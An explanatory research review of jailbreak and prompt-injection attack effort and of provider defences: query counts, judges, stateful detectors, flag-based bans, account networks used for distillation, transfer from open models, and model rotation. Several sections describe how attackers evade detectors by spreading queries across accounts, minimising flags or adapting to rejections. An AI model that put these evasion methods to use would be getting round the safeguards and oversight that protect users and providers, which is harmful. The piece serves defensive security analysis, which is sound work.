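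Skilled people may need fewer queries than an automated search. Before this test, human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours on Constitutional Classifiers and found one fully successful attack. Even at one prompt a minute, they would have sent about 222,000 queries, a third of what the automated attack used.

### How the judge changes the result

A success rate also depends on who or what judges the replies. Researchers usually use an automated judge, because hundreds of thousands of replies are too many for people to read.

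*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when the judge only checked for phrases typical of a refusal, but 2.7%, the lowest, when another language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

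The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack does better. On the same model, an attack that rewrites the request outperformed one that wraps it in a science-fiction story, 64% to 32%, but the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 replies per request and the story attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each at most five replies, the story attack did better, 66% to 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

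In another experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. None of the requests had succeeded on a single attempt according to any of the three judges. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% according to the refusal check and 50% according to the stricter language model. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. The models are small and old by current standards, but the experiment shows that a model that refuses a request once may still comply when the request is repeated.

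Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that never gives harmful help will appear broken on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, assuming the mistakes are independent. Such mistakes can be common. On one set of replies, the more lenient of Biroli's judges marked 4.4% as harmful and the stricter one 0.3%. In a blind check, a human agreed with 14% of the lenient judge's positive verdicts and 79% of the stricter one's.

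A judge may give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, judged successful jailbreaks repeatedly and counted only those that the judge marked as harmful ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the drop disappeared when they turned off the randomness in the judge's output. They used very few requests, so the exact figures are uncertain. A success rate of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts, the judge and the judge's settings.

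### Counting computation instead of queries

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a query count does not show how much effort an attack takes, because a step in one attack can require far more computation than a step in another. They propose measuring attacks by the total number of arithmetic operations, including those of the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

They compared GCG and PAIR, the adaptive methods that Kaneko and Baldwin also used, with an attack that picks from eight ready-made templates, such as role-play. Only GCG needs the model's weights. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

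| Attack | Success rate after ten steps | Computation to break half the requests (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73% | 400 |
| PAIR | 97% | 39 |
| Templates | 94% | 23 |

PAIR and the templates look almost equally effective after ten steps, but to break half the requests, PAIR needs 1.7 times as much computation as the templates, and GCG needs about 18 times as much. Each GCG step counts as one query, although it runs 128 candidate prompts through the model.

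Measured this way, a larger model is not much safer against attacks that take little effort. Increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the effort needed for GCG by 20, but for the templates by only 2.8. In a model with extra safety training, the effort needed to break half the requests also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at opposite extremes. An average over all requests can therefore hide a weakness in the type of harm that matters most.

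Computation is a better measure of the total resources an attack takes, but a provider setting a query limit still needs the query count. The provider can see how many queries arrive, but it can't see or restrict what an attacker computes between them. For the attacks on the two deployed systems, AISI's figures in dollars and queries are also easier to use than an estimate of arithmetic operations, since outsiders don't know the size of the models.

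### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Some developers now report how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts. These reports mostly cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward private messages.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most others were between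 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1 did much worse in a second test, on coding tasks, where Gray Swan used an automated attacker it had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario, 9.3% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's detectors for hidden instructions reduced this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. The same model had single-attempt success rates of 0.1% and 9.3% in the two tests, so the choice of attacker matters at least as much as the number of attempts.

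Results from earlier models follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The last column below shows what the formula for independent attempts would predict if every scenario were equally easy to break:

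| Model and test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Actual success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 79% | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, no detectors | 9.3% | 200 | 78% | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with detectors | 2.05% | 200 | 45% | 98% |
| Opus 5, coding, with detectors | 0.39% | 200 | 28% | 54% |

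In every row, the attacker broke fewer scenarios than the formula predicts, because the successes were concentrated in the easy ones. For Opus 4.5, the share of scenarios left unbroken fell by 30% between one attempt and ten, and by 44% between ten and 100. Biroli's model would predict this acceleration, although Biroli studied jailbreaks of much smaller models.

Anthropic describes its coding test as deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Someone who sends an email with a hidden instruction also doesn't normally see the agent's reply, and may learn only whether the stolen messages arrive. An adaptive search that needs hundreds of thousands of answers would be very hard to run with so little feedback. But the attacker could develop the instruction on their own account, where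 they can see the answers.

The attacker can also send the same email to many people. If it has an independent 0.1% chance of working on each recipient's agent, sending it to 1,000 people gives a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, the chance could be much lower, because the email's results will tend to be correlated across agents that run the same model in the same way. Each attempt runs on a recipient's account, so a limit on the attacker's own account doesn't restrict the number of attempts.

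## Can a provider enforce a query limit?

A provider can easily count the queries each account sends. A limit on an attacker is harder to enforce, because an attacker can open many accounts and mix attack queries with ordinary ones. The provider has to recognise which queries belong to the same attack, preferably before it succeeds, without blocking too many honest users.

### Looking for similar queries

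Most query-based attacks on image classifiers send many slightly altered copies of one image. Honest users rarely do this, so a long run of near-copies suggests an attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built an early defence on this observation in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

One defence stores each account's queries for a limited time. A neural network turns every image into a short list of numbers that barely changes if the image is slightly rotated or shifted. For each new query, the defence finds the most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account.

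Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order. They suggest sometimes waiting for a few more queries before the ban, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. They measure the defence by how many accounts an attacker has to open before finding an adversarial example.

An attacker can avoid this defence by spreading the queries across many accounts. The defence takes an average over the 50 most similar queries from one account, so an account that sends only 25 near-copies may never trigger it. At that rate, an attack with 5,000 queries would need 200 accounts.

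*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with stored queries from all accounts. It rounds an image's pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into segments and computes a hash of each segment, a short code that changes completely if anything in the segment changes. It keeps up to 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. Because of the rounding, a small change to the image leaves many segments unchanged, so near-copies share many hashes. Blacklight rejects any query whose fingerprint shares too many hashes with an earlier one.

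Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five leading attacks, which typically need thousands of queries. It detected most of them within two to six queries. Even attackers who continued after detection never succeeded, whereas 78% to 100% of such attacks succeeded against the earlier defence. Blacklight deletes its stored fingerprints every day or two, but an attacker who waited for each deletion would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

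Blacklight is weaker against attacks that need few queries. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who learn from each query exactly how the image should change. Blacklight caught all attacks of one type but missed 19% of those of another type.

### Attackers who learn what the detector catches

These results did not hold against attacks designed for the defences. An attacker can infer from each rejection or ban that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this information to adapt six existing attacks. Against four defences, including Blacklight, the best of the adapted attacks raised success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. Various changes to the defences did not help much.

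A detector is itself a classifier, so an attacker can learn about its decision boundary by querying. The provider can make its reactions less informative, for example by delaying bans. It could also return a plausible wrong answer instead of a rejection, but an honest user who triggered the detector by mistake would not know the answer was wrong.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, look for a second sign of an attack besides similarity between queries. A similarity check alone can mistake a surveillance camera for an attacker, because the camera sends many nearly identical images. But the camera's images don't depend on the model's answers, while an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern over time in the model's confidence scores. Their method first picks out groups of similar queries, using secret random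 choices to make the similarity check harder to evade, and then looks for this pattern.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, the method detected up to 100% of attack sequences and raised false alarms at a rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier method. They report that it also resists Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack. But that attack predates the check on confidence scores, so an attack designed to get past both checks would be a fairer test.

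It is unclear how well similarity checks work for language models. Someone looking for a jailbreak can reword the prompt completely, so the queries need not be near-copies. Honest users also send many near-copies. A company may run thousands of documents through the same prompt template, and people often revise a prompt until they like the answer.

### Catching attacks without blocking honest users

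A provider can catch more attacks by flagging queries that are less similar to each other, but this also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues measured this trade-off for Blacklight and a similar defence in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), using up to a million images. At every threshold, a higher detection rate came with more false alarms. The more widely an attacker spread the queries, the more false alarms the provider had to accept for the same detection rate.

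Hooda and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the detection rate for a given rate of false alarms. The general version of this limit is of little use for realistic attacks, because it falls noticeably below 100% only if the attacker's changes are at least about as large as the average distance between two unrelated images. Their experiments are better evidence of the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

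Because most queries are legitimate, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag more legitimate queries than attack queries. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 1,000 come from attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attack queries and flags 0.1% of legitimate ones would flag 990 attack queries and about 10,000 legitimate ones. More than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, so the provider can't reasonably ban an account for a single flag.

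### Why flags matter more than queries

A provider can notice many attacks without comparing queries at all. A filter for harmful content already labels each query, and an attacker who is looking for a way past the filter will trigger it repeatedly. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the number of flagged queries therefore matters more than the total. On a social network, someone can upload 1,000 holiday photos without any trouble, but a few images that the filter labels as obscene can get the account suspended. They measure the cost of an attack as

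cost = all queries × cost per query + flagged queries × extra cost per flag

Most earlier attacks were designed to keep only the total number of queries low. In tests on ImageNet, the filter flagged about half or more of the queries in each of five attacks. The attack that used the fewest queries needed only 328, but the filter flagged 244 of them.

An attacker can reduce the number of flags by searching differently. Many attacks repeatedly locate the decision boundary on a line between a harmless image and a harmful one. The fastest method is to halve the interval each time, which takes about 10 queries to locate the boundary to one part in 1,000. On average, half of these queries fall on the harmful side and get flagged.

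The attacker can instead start at the harmless end and move towards the harmful image one step at a time. The first flag shows where the boundary is, but reaching it can take 1,000 queries. As a compromise, the attacker can move about 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then return to the last harmless point and take single steps until the second flag. This is the same problem as the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, given only a few eggs.

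| Search method | Queries, at most | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the interval | About 10 | About 5 |
| Large steps, then single steps | About 63 | 2 |
| Single steps | About 1,000 | 1 |

With these figures, the two-stage search is better for the attacker than halving if one flag is as bad as more than about 18 ordinary queries. Single steps are best if it is as bad as more than about 940. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flag there is as bad as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries, so an attacker on those sites would prefer single steps.

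The reduction in flags over a whole attack is smaller, because attacks also make queries that can't be rearranged in this way. Against a commercial filter for obscene images, the adapted attack drew 79 flags in 311 queries, compared with 172 flags in 225 queries for the original. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations. An attacker who abandons each account at that point would need 12 accounts for the adapted attack and 25 for the original. For another family of attacks, the best adapted version reduced flags by less than half but needed hundreds of times as many queries in total.

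A limit on flags also strengthens the guarantee from Theorem 1. Suppose an account may send 1,000 queries, the provider bans it at the fifth flag, and the attacker learns only which queries triggered the filter. There are about eight trillion possible patterns of flags, so the attacker can learn at most 43 bits from one account, compared with up to 1,000 without the ban. An attack on the spam filter with 1,000 magic words requires at least 4,500 bits, so it would take at least 105 accounts. This calculation does not apply to a language model, because its unflagged replies can reveal much more.

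### Banning accounts after five flags

Suppose a provider bans every account at its fifth flag, and its filter flags 0.1% of honest queries at random. An honest user who makes 1,000 queries gets one flag on average and has about a 0.4% chance of a ban. AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers used about 660,000 queries. If the filter flagged about 45% of them, the attack would draw 300,000 flags and need 60,000 accounts.

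The provider can choose a different number of flags:

| Flags before a ban | Honest users banned after 1,000 queries | Accounts needed for 300,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 2 | 26% | 150,000 |
| 3 | 8% | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 60,000 |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 30,000 |

Raising the threshold from one flag to five protects nearly all of these honest users, while the attacker still needs a fifth as many accounts as before. Replacing banned accounts can also cost an attacker far more than queries do. At an assumed $1 each, 60,000 accounts would cost about 180 times the $330 cost of AISI's attack.

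The policy is much more likely to ban some honest users than the table suggests. Some people have legitimate reasons to ask about sensitive subjects, so the filter flags them more often. If it flags 1% of a biologist's questions, the biologist has a 97% chance of being banned within 1,000 queries. An ordinary user who makes 10,000 queries has the same chance, because flags keep adding up.

To protect heavy users, the provider could ban an account only if it gets five flags within 1,000 queries. But an attacker could then hide four flagged queries among 996 obviously harmless ones and never trigger a ban. An attack that draws 300,000 flags would take 75 million queries and cost about $37,500 at the price per query that AISI paid. The rule would make the attack over 100 times as expensive, but the attacker would no longer need thousands of accounts.

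### Attackers with thousands of accounts

Most individuals could not control anywhere near sixty thousand accounts, but some organisations already control networks approaching this size. The best figures on these networks come from distillation (training one model on another's answers). AI companies routinely distil their own models but usually forbid competitors from distilling them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

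In June 2026, Anthropic made a similar accusation against people linked to Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. According to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), the accused used about 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
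| People linked to Alibaba | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 |

The second campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many honest users exceed. A daily per-account limit low enough to stop it would make the service much less useful. But together, the accounts made about 640,000 exchanges per day, almost as many queries as AISI used in its entire attack on Constitutional Classifiers.

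Later disclosures describe still larger campaigns. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. It is unclear whether this includes the exchanges that Anthropic reported in June. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models, which was under way by early July.

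Older research assumed attackers would have far fewer accounts. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence against model copying as successful because it could force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts for each copied model. That would be a serious obstacle for someone who has to open every account by hand, but not for a customer of a proxy service with 20,000 accounts.

Providers can sometimes recognise a network of accounts even if no single account looks suspicious. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar queries at coordinated times. Anthropic also linked accounts using IP addresses and other technical data, and exchanged information with other companies. A prompt that looks ordinary can reveal a campaign when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The proxy service with 20,000 accounts made detection harder by mixing distillation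 queries with unrelated requests from its other customers.

Detection can also come too late. Anthropic found MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, but MiniMax made more than 13 million exchanges in total, about 20 times as many queries as AISI's attack needed. However, most distillation prompts look harmless and trigger few filters, whereas a search for a jailbreak keeps triggering them. The distillation figures show that some attackers can obtain tens of thousands of accounts, but not how quickly a provider would ban accounts used to search for jailbreaks.

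### Checking identities and limiting answers

Identity checks can make each account more expensive. If a check raised the price of an account from $1 to $50, the 60,000 accounts in the example would cost $3 million instead of $60,000. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers had exploited most. It did not say what these customers now have to provide.

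An attacker can avoid an identity check by using the account of someone who has already passed it. ClawBeat's summary mentions stolen credit cards and API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key comes with a real customer's history and reputation, and a ban would also cut off that customer.

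Anthropic has recently had more success by restricting what distillers can learn from the answers. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods, which limit access to Claude's reasoning, have reduced the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026) reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

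The false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that the safeguards can still block a legitimate request and that the customer may have to pay for it anyway.

A 99% reduction would hurt a distiller more than it would hurt someone looking for a jailbreak, because a distiller needs a large amount of data and would lose almost all of it. Losing 99% of the useful answers might make a jailbreak search take 100 times as many queries, but a single success could still be enough.

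### From attack effort to a risk estimate

A provider can't stop every attacker, so it needs some way to judge whether its limits and bans are good enough. One approach is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant.

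The developer first hires testers to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many real attackers that effort would deter, and how much harm the assistant would still help to cause. The developer repeats the estimate while the assistant is in use, so that it can respond if the risk rises.

In a simplified example of the argument, with invented numbers, 100 people a year would try to use the assistant to carry out a certain kind of attack. With unrestricted help, 2% of them would succeed, compared with 0.5% without the assistant, so an unprotected assistant would cause 1.5 additional successful attacks a year. If getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours and only one in ten people would persist that long, that number falls to 0.15, or about one attack every seven years.

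Bans count as additional effort. If the testers are flagged 300 times before they succeed, and the provider bans each account at its fifth flag, they need 60 accounts. If opening each one takes 20 minutes, the bans account for 20 of the 100 hours. But if a proxy service can supply a new account in a minute, the bans add only one hour. The testers therefore need the same ways of obtaining accounts that real attackers have.

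The estimate also has to include attackers who reuse someone else's jailbreak. If a jailbreak becomes public, the next attacker may need minutes instead of 100 hours. Suppose the provider takes a week to fix it and attempts are spread evenly over the year. With no effective safeguards for that week, the assistant would cause about 0.03 additional successful attacks, a fifth of the yearly total with safeguards. Five such weeks a year would roughly double the risk.

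The weakest step is estimating how many attackers the required effort would deter. A developer can measure how long its testers take and repeat the test with more skilled people, but it has little data on how many people would attempt a rare and serious attack, or how long they would persist. If four in ten people, rather than one in ten, would spend 100 hours, the risk in the example is four times as high, even though every measurement of the safeguards is the same. The people most likely to persist may also be the most capable, in which case the safeguards would mainly deter people who would have failed anyway.

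## What can an attacker do without querying the target, and can the count be reset?

A query limit restricts only what an attacker sends to the provider's model. The attacker can do part of the search for a jailbreak on a different model, or use one that someone else has already found, and neither adds to the provider's query count. The provider can change the model in the hope of making the attacker's knowledge useless.

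### Attacks prepared on another model

An attack transfers if someone prepares it on one model and it also works on another. Against a language model, an attacker often doesn't need to train a substitute on the target's answers, because many capable models are free to download. The attacker can then do the trial and error on their own hardware, without a filter flagging the attempts or anyone banning their account.

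In *JailBound* (2026), prompts prepared on one mid-sized Qwen model succeeded 24% of the time on one of Meta's Llama models and 61% of the time on a newer Qwen model. The prompts transferred least to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google's Gemini models in between. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, a survey from the same year, prepared attacks on four models and tried them on three others. The attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

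Models that represent text in similar ways tend to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared all 380 pairings of 20 open models and found that no very similar pair had low jailbreak transfer, though some dissimilar models also shared strong jailbreaks. Attacks can also transfer between models of very different sizes. In one example from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a prompt prepared on a model with 70 billion parameters also worked on one with 125 million.

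A low transfer rate protects a provider less than it seems to, because an attacker can prepare more prompts without querying the target. Suppose each prepared prompt has an independent 2% chance of working on the target. An attacker who sends 100 of them has an 87% chance of at least one success. In practice the chance would be lower, since prompts prepared in the same way tend to fail together. But 100 queries is far fewer than the 660,000 that AISI's automated attack used on Constitutional Classifiers.

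Transfer also undermines Theorem 1's assumption that the attacker is uncertain about the target's decision boundary. If an attack prepared on other models works on 1% of the models that the provider's training could have produced, *p* is at least 1% and the theorem's guarantee is at most seven queries. If it works on half of them, the guarantee is one query.

Published transfer rates don't measure *p* directly. They average over many prompts and usually compare models from different developers, whereas *p* concerns the different models that one developer's training could have produced. To estimate *p*, a provider would need to train its model several times, which is too expensive for large language models.

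### Models with public weights

Głuch and Urbanke point out that an attacker who can compute a model's answers needs no queries, so a model with public weights has a query complexity of zero.

Publishing a model also removes the provider's other defences. The provider can't see flagged prompts, ban users or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

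A query limit can still protect the parts of a service that remain secret. If a company runs a public model behind a private filter, the attacker can develop a jailbreak on their own copy of the model but has to query the service to learn what the filter blocks. The protection from the limit then depends entirely on the attacker's uncertainty about the filter.

Public weights may also make it easier to attack closed models that a company builds from them. An attacker can start from the same public model, add similar safety training and use the result as a substitute for the target. How well this works depends on how much the company's own training changes the model's weaknesses.

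### Jailbreaks that users share

Once one person has found a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it without repeating the search. JailbreakChat, a website active in 2023, collected universal jailbreak prompts with a gap where users could insert their own request. Visitors voted for the ones that worked, and the site listed the most popular first. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) describe in *JailbreaksOverTime* how users discover a jailbreak, promote it online and then adopt it widely. They believe most jailbreaks in real use are universal.

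Each later user may need only a few queries, so even a very strict limit per user would not stop them. Such a limit also may not stop the original search, because a group of people can divide the queries among themselves.

Attackers don't have to cooperate during the search. Suppose a query limit leaves each user with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If 20,000 people try independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can publish the jailbreak. For universal jailbreaks, the provider therefore needs a guarantee that holds against all attackers' combined queries.

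Sharing a jailbreak also has a drawback for attackers, because the provider can read the same websites. A jailbreak that thousands of people use is much easier to notice than one its finder keeps private.

### How a new key restarts the count for a cipher

Cryptographers also limit how much they use a secret key, but they can restart the count by switching to a new one. A block cipher such as AES scrambles data in blocks of *n* bits. Under a single key, two different blocks never give the same result, because otherwise the receiver couldn't tell which one to restore. Random results would occasionally match, so an attacker who sees the results for many different blocks without a match can tell that they aren't random.

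Among *q* blocks there are about *q*²/2 pairs, and two random blocks coincide with probability 1/2^*n*. The attacker's advantage, which measures how much better than chance they can distinguish the cipher from random output, is therefore at most about

*q*² / 2^(*n*+1)

If the attacker sees 2^32 blocks, or about four billion, this is 1/2 for 64-bit blocks and 2^−65 for 128-bit blocks. With 64-bit blocks, that is only 34 gigabytes of data.

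Suppose someone using 64-bit blocks changes the key every 2^20 (about a million) blocks. The attacker's advantage is then at most 2^−25 for each key. Scrambling 2^32 blocks takes 4,096 keys, so the total advantage is at most 2^−13, or about one in 8,000, compared with one in two if the key never changes.

This works because the user chooses each key independently. Even someone who knows the old key completely has learned nothing about the new one.

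A model would benefit in the same way if each retraining gave it new weaknesses unrelated to the old ones. In the spam filter with one magic word among 2,048, the attacker needed nine queries for an even chance of success. If the provider retrained the filter with a new random word every five queries, the attacker would have about a 3% chance in each period and would need about 110 queries for an even chance. A successful attack would also stop working at the next retraining. But even a perfect reset only returns the attacker's chance to *p*, so it helps little if a prepared attack already works on most versions of the model.

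### Replacing the model every thousand queries

Amich and Eshete (2021) tested regular model replacement on image classifiers in *Morphence*. Their defence answers queries from a pool of ten models and replaces the whole pool after 1,000 queries. To create each model, it adds random noise to the weights of a common base model and retrains the result on images shifted or rotated in a particular way. It also trains several of the ten on adversarial examples. For each query, it returns the answer of the most confident model.

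Amich and Eshete tested whether replacing the pool made old attacks useless. They found adversarial examples by querying the first pool, then tried the successful ones on four later pools. Of these, 87% failed on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but only 21% failed on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs.

The new models were not independent, because they all came from the same base model. A follow-up paper, *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022), notes that attacks usually transfer well between models made this way. Transfer also has other causes. *Ares* (2022) examined a pool of two models with different architectures and found that even a failed attack on one gave the attacker useful information about the other. The two models responded similarly to small changes in an image.

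*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) later tested Morphence and three similar defences on malware detectors. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same input up to 10,000 times and inferred from the timing of changes in its answer that it replaced its models after at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish each attack before the next replacement.

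Most attacks in their tests also needed far fewer than 1,000 queries. Most of the defences failed within 100 to 150 queries on average. Morphence resisted slightly better when attackers had few queries, but they could still evade it. Rashid and Such recommend replacing models at random or fixed times, so that the schedule doesn't depend on how many queries users send.

Amich and Eshete chose an interval of 1,000 queries to suit their test of 5,000 queries, and did not derive it from a proved minimum. In general, they set the interval by how quickly the provider can produce new models. With a cipher, by contrast, users can calculate from the formula when to change the key.

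Frequent replacement would also be impractical for a large service. A provider that received 10 million queries a day and followed Morphence's schedule would need 10,000 new pools, or 100,000 models, every day.

### Would a retrained language model be a new key?

The best evidence on whether retraining changes a language model's weaknesses comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 75 small language models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models differed only in their pretraining run, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, and sent each of the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, repeating every prompt 20 times.

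For each pair of models, they took the tenth of the prompts that worked best on the first and measured how well those prompts worked on the second. They also looked at prompts that got past a model's refusals at least nine times in ten:

| What the provider changes | Success of the best prompts, compared with the old model | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the safety training | 99% | 75% |
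| The pretraining run | 93% | 61% |
| The pretraining run and the training text | 92% | 59% |

Repeating the safety training hardly affects the best prompts. Even a new pretraining run makes them only 7% less successful, so an attacker would keep most of their advantage against the new model.

Chang and colleagues emphasise the differences, which matter more to someone comparing attacks. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed in first place after a new pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. But an attacker only needs a template to keep working, even if it is no longer the best.

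The last column of the table gives a rough idea of *p*. If a single prompt reliably works on 61% of newly pretrained models, Theorem 1 guarantees at most one query against an attacker who already has that prompt. To reset the count, a provider would need this share to be close to zero.

These results may not apply to large commercial models, because the models tested had only a billion parameters. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and correcting for this with human labels lowered the average success rate from 53% to 28%. The prompts came from public collections, which probably favour jailbreaks that work on many models. A prompt that an attacker had tuned to one model might survive retraining less often.

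Such a reset would in any case take far more computing than generating a new encryption key, which takes a fraction of a second. Chang and colleagues cite pretraining runs for seven-billion-parameter models that took about 15,000 hours on a single graphics processor, and leading models are much larger.

An attacker may also be able to tell which model is running after retraining. The pattern of which prompts worked, measured on 50 random prompts, identified a model's pretraining run 98% of the time, even after new safety training. With 20 replies per prompt, that takes 1,000 queries. An attacker who had recorded the old pattern could use a similar test to check whether the provider had replaced the model or only repeated its safety training.

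### Patching the safeguard after an attack

A provider can also leave the model alone and update the filter in front of it each time it discovers a jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) proposes this as an alternative to building a filter that withstands every attack. A language model writes many prompts similar to the jailbreak but for other harmful requests. The provider then trains the filter on these prompts, along with harmless ones to keep it from blocking too much.

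Peng and colleagues tested the method with six jailbreak strategies and three language models. After the filter had seen one example of each strategy, new attacks that used the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions of the strategies succeeded less than 1/15 as often. When the filter had only the original examples, 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it also had 1,000 variations for each strategy, written by the language model. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

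Patching blocks one jailbreak and its close variants, but unlike a new key, it does not reset the count, because attackers keep everything else they have learned about the filter. Patching was less effective against modified versions of a jailbreak, so attackers can recover part of what they lost. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how the provider updates the filter might design attacks to get around the updates.

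Some later systems update quickly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) took 2 to 38 training steps (median 2) to reach its best performance against each new attack. It adapted more slowly to requests in code or in Zulu, and often remained weaker against them.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used in its commercial filter since April 2026. It adapts the filter to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

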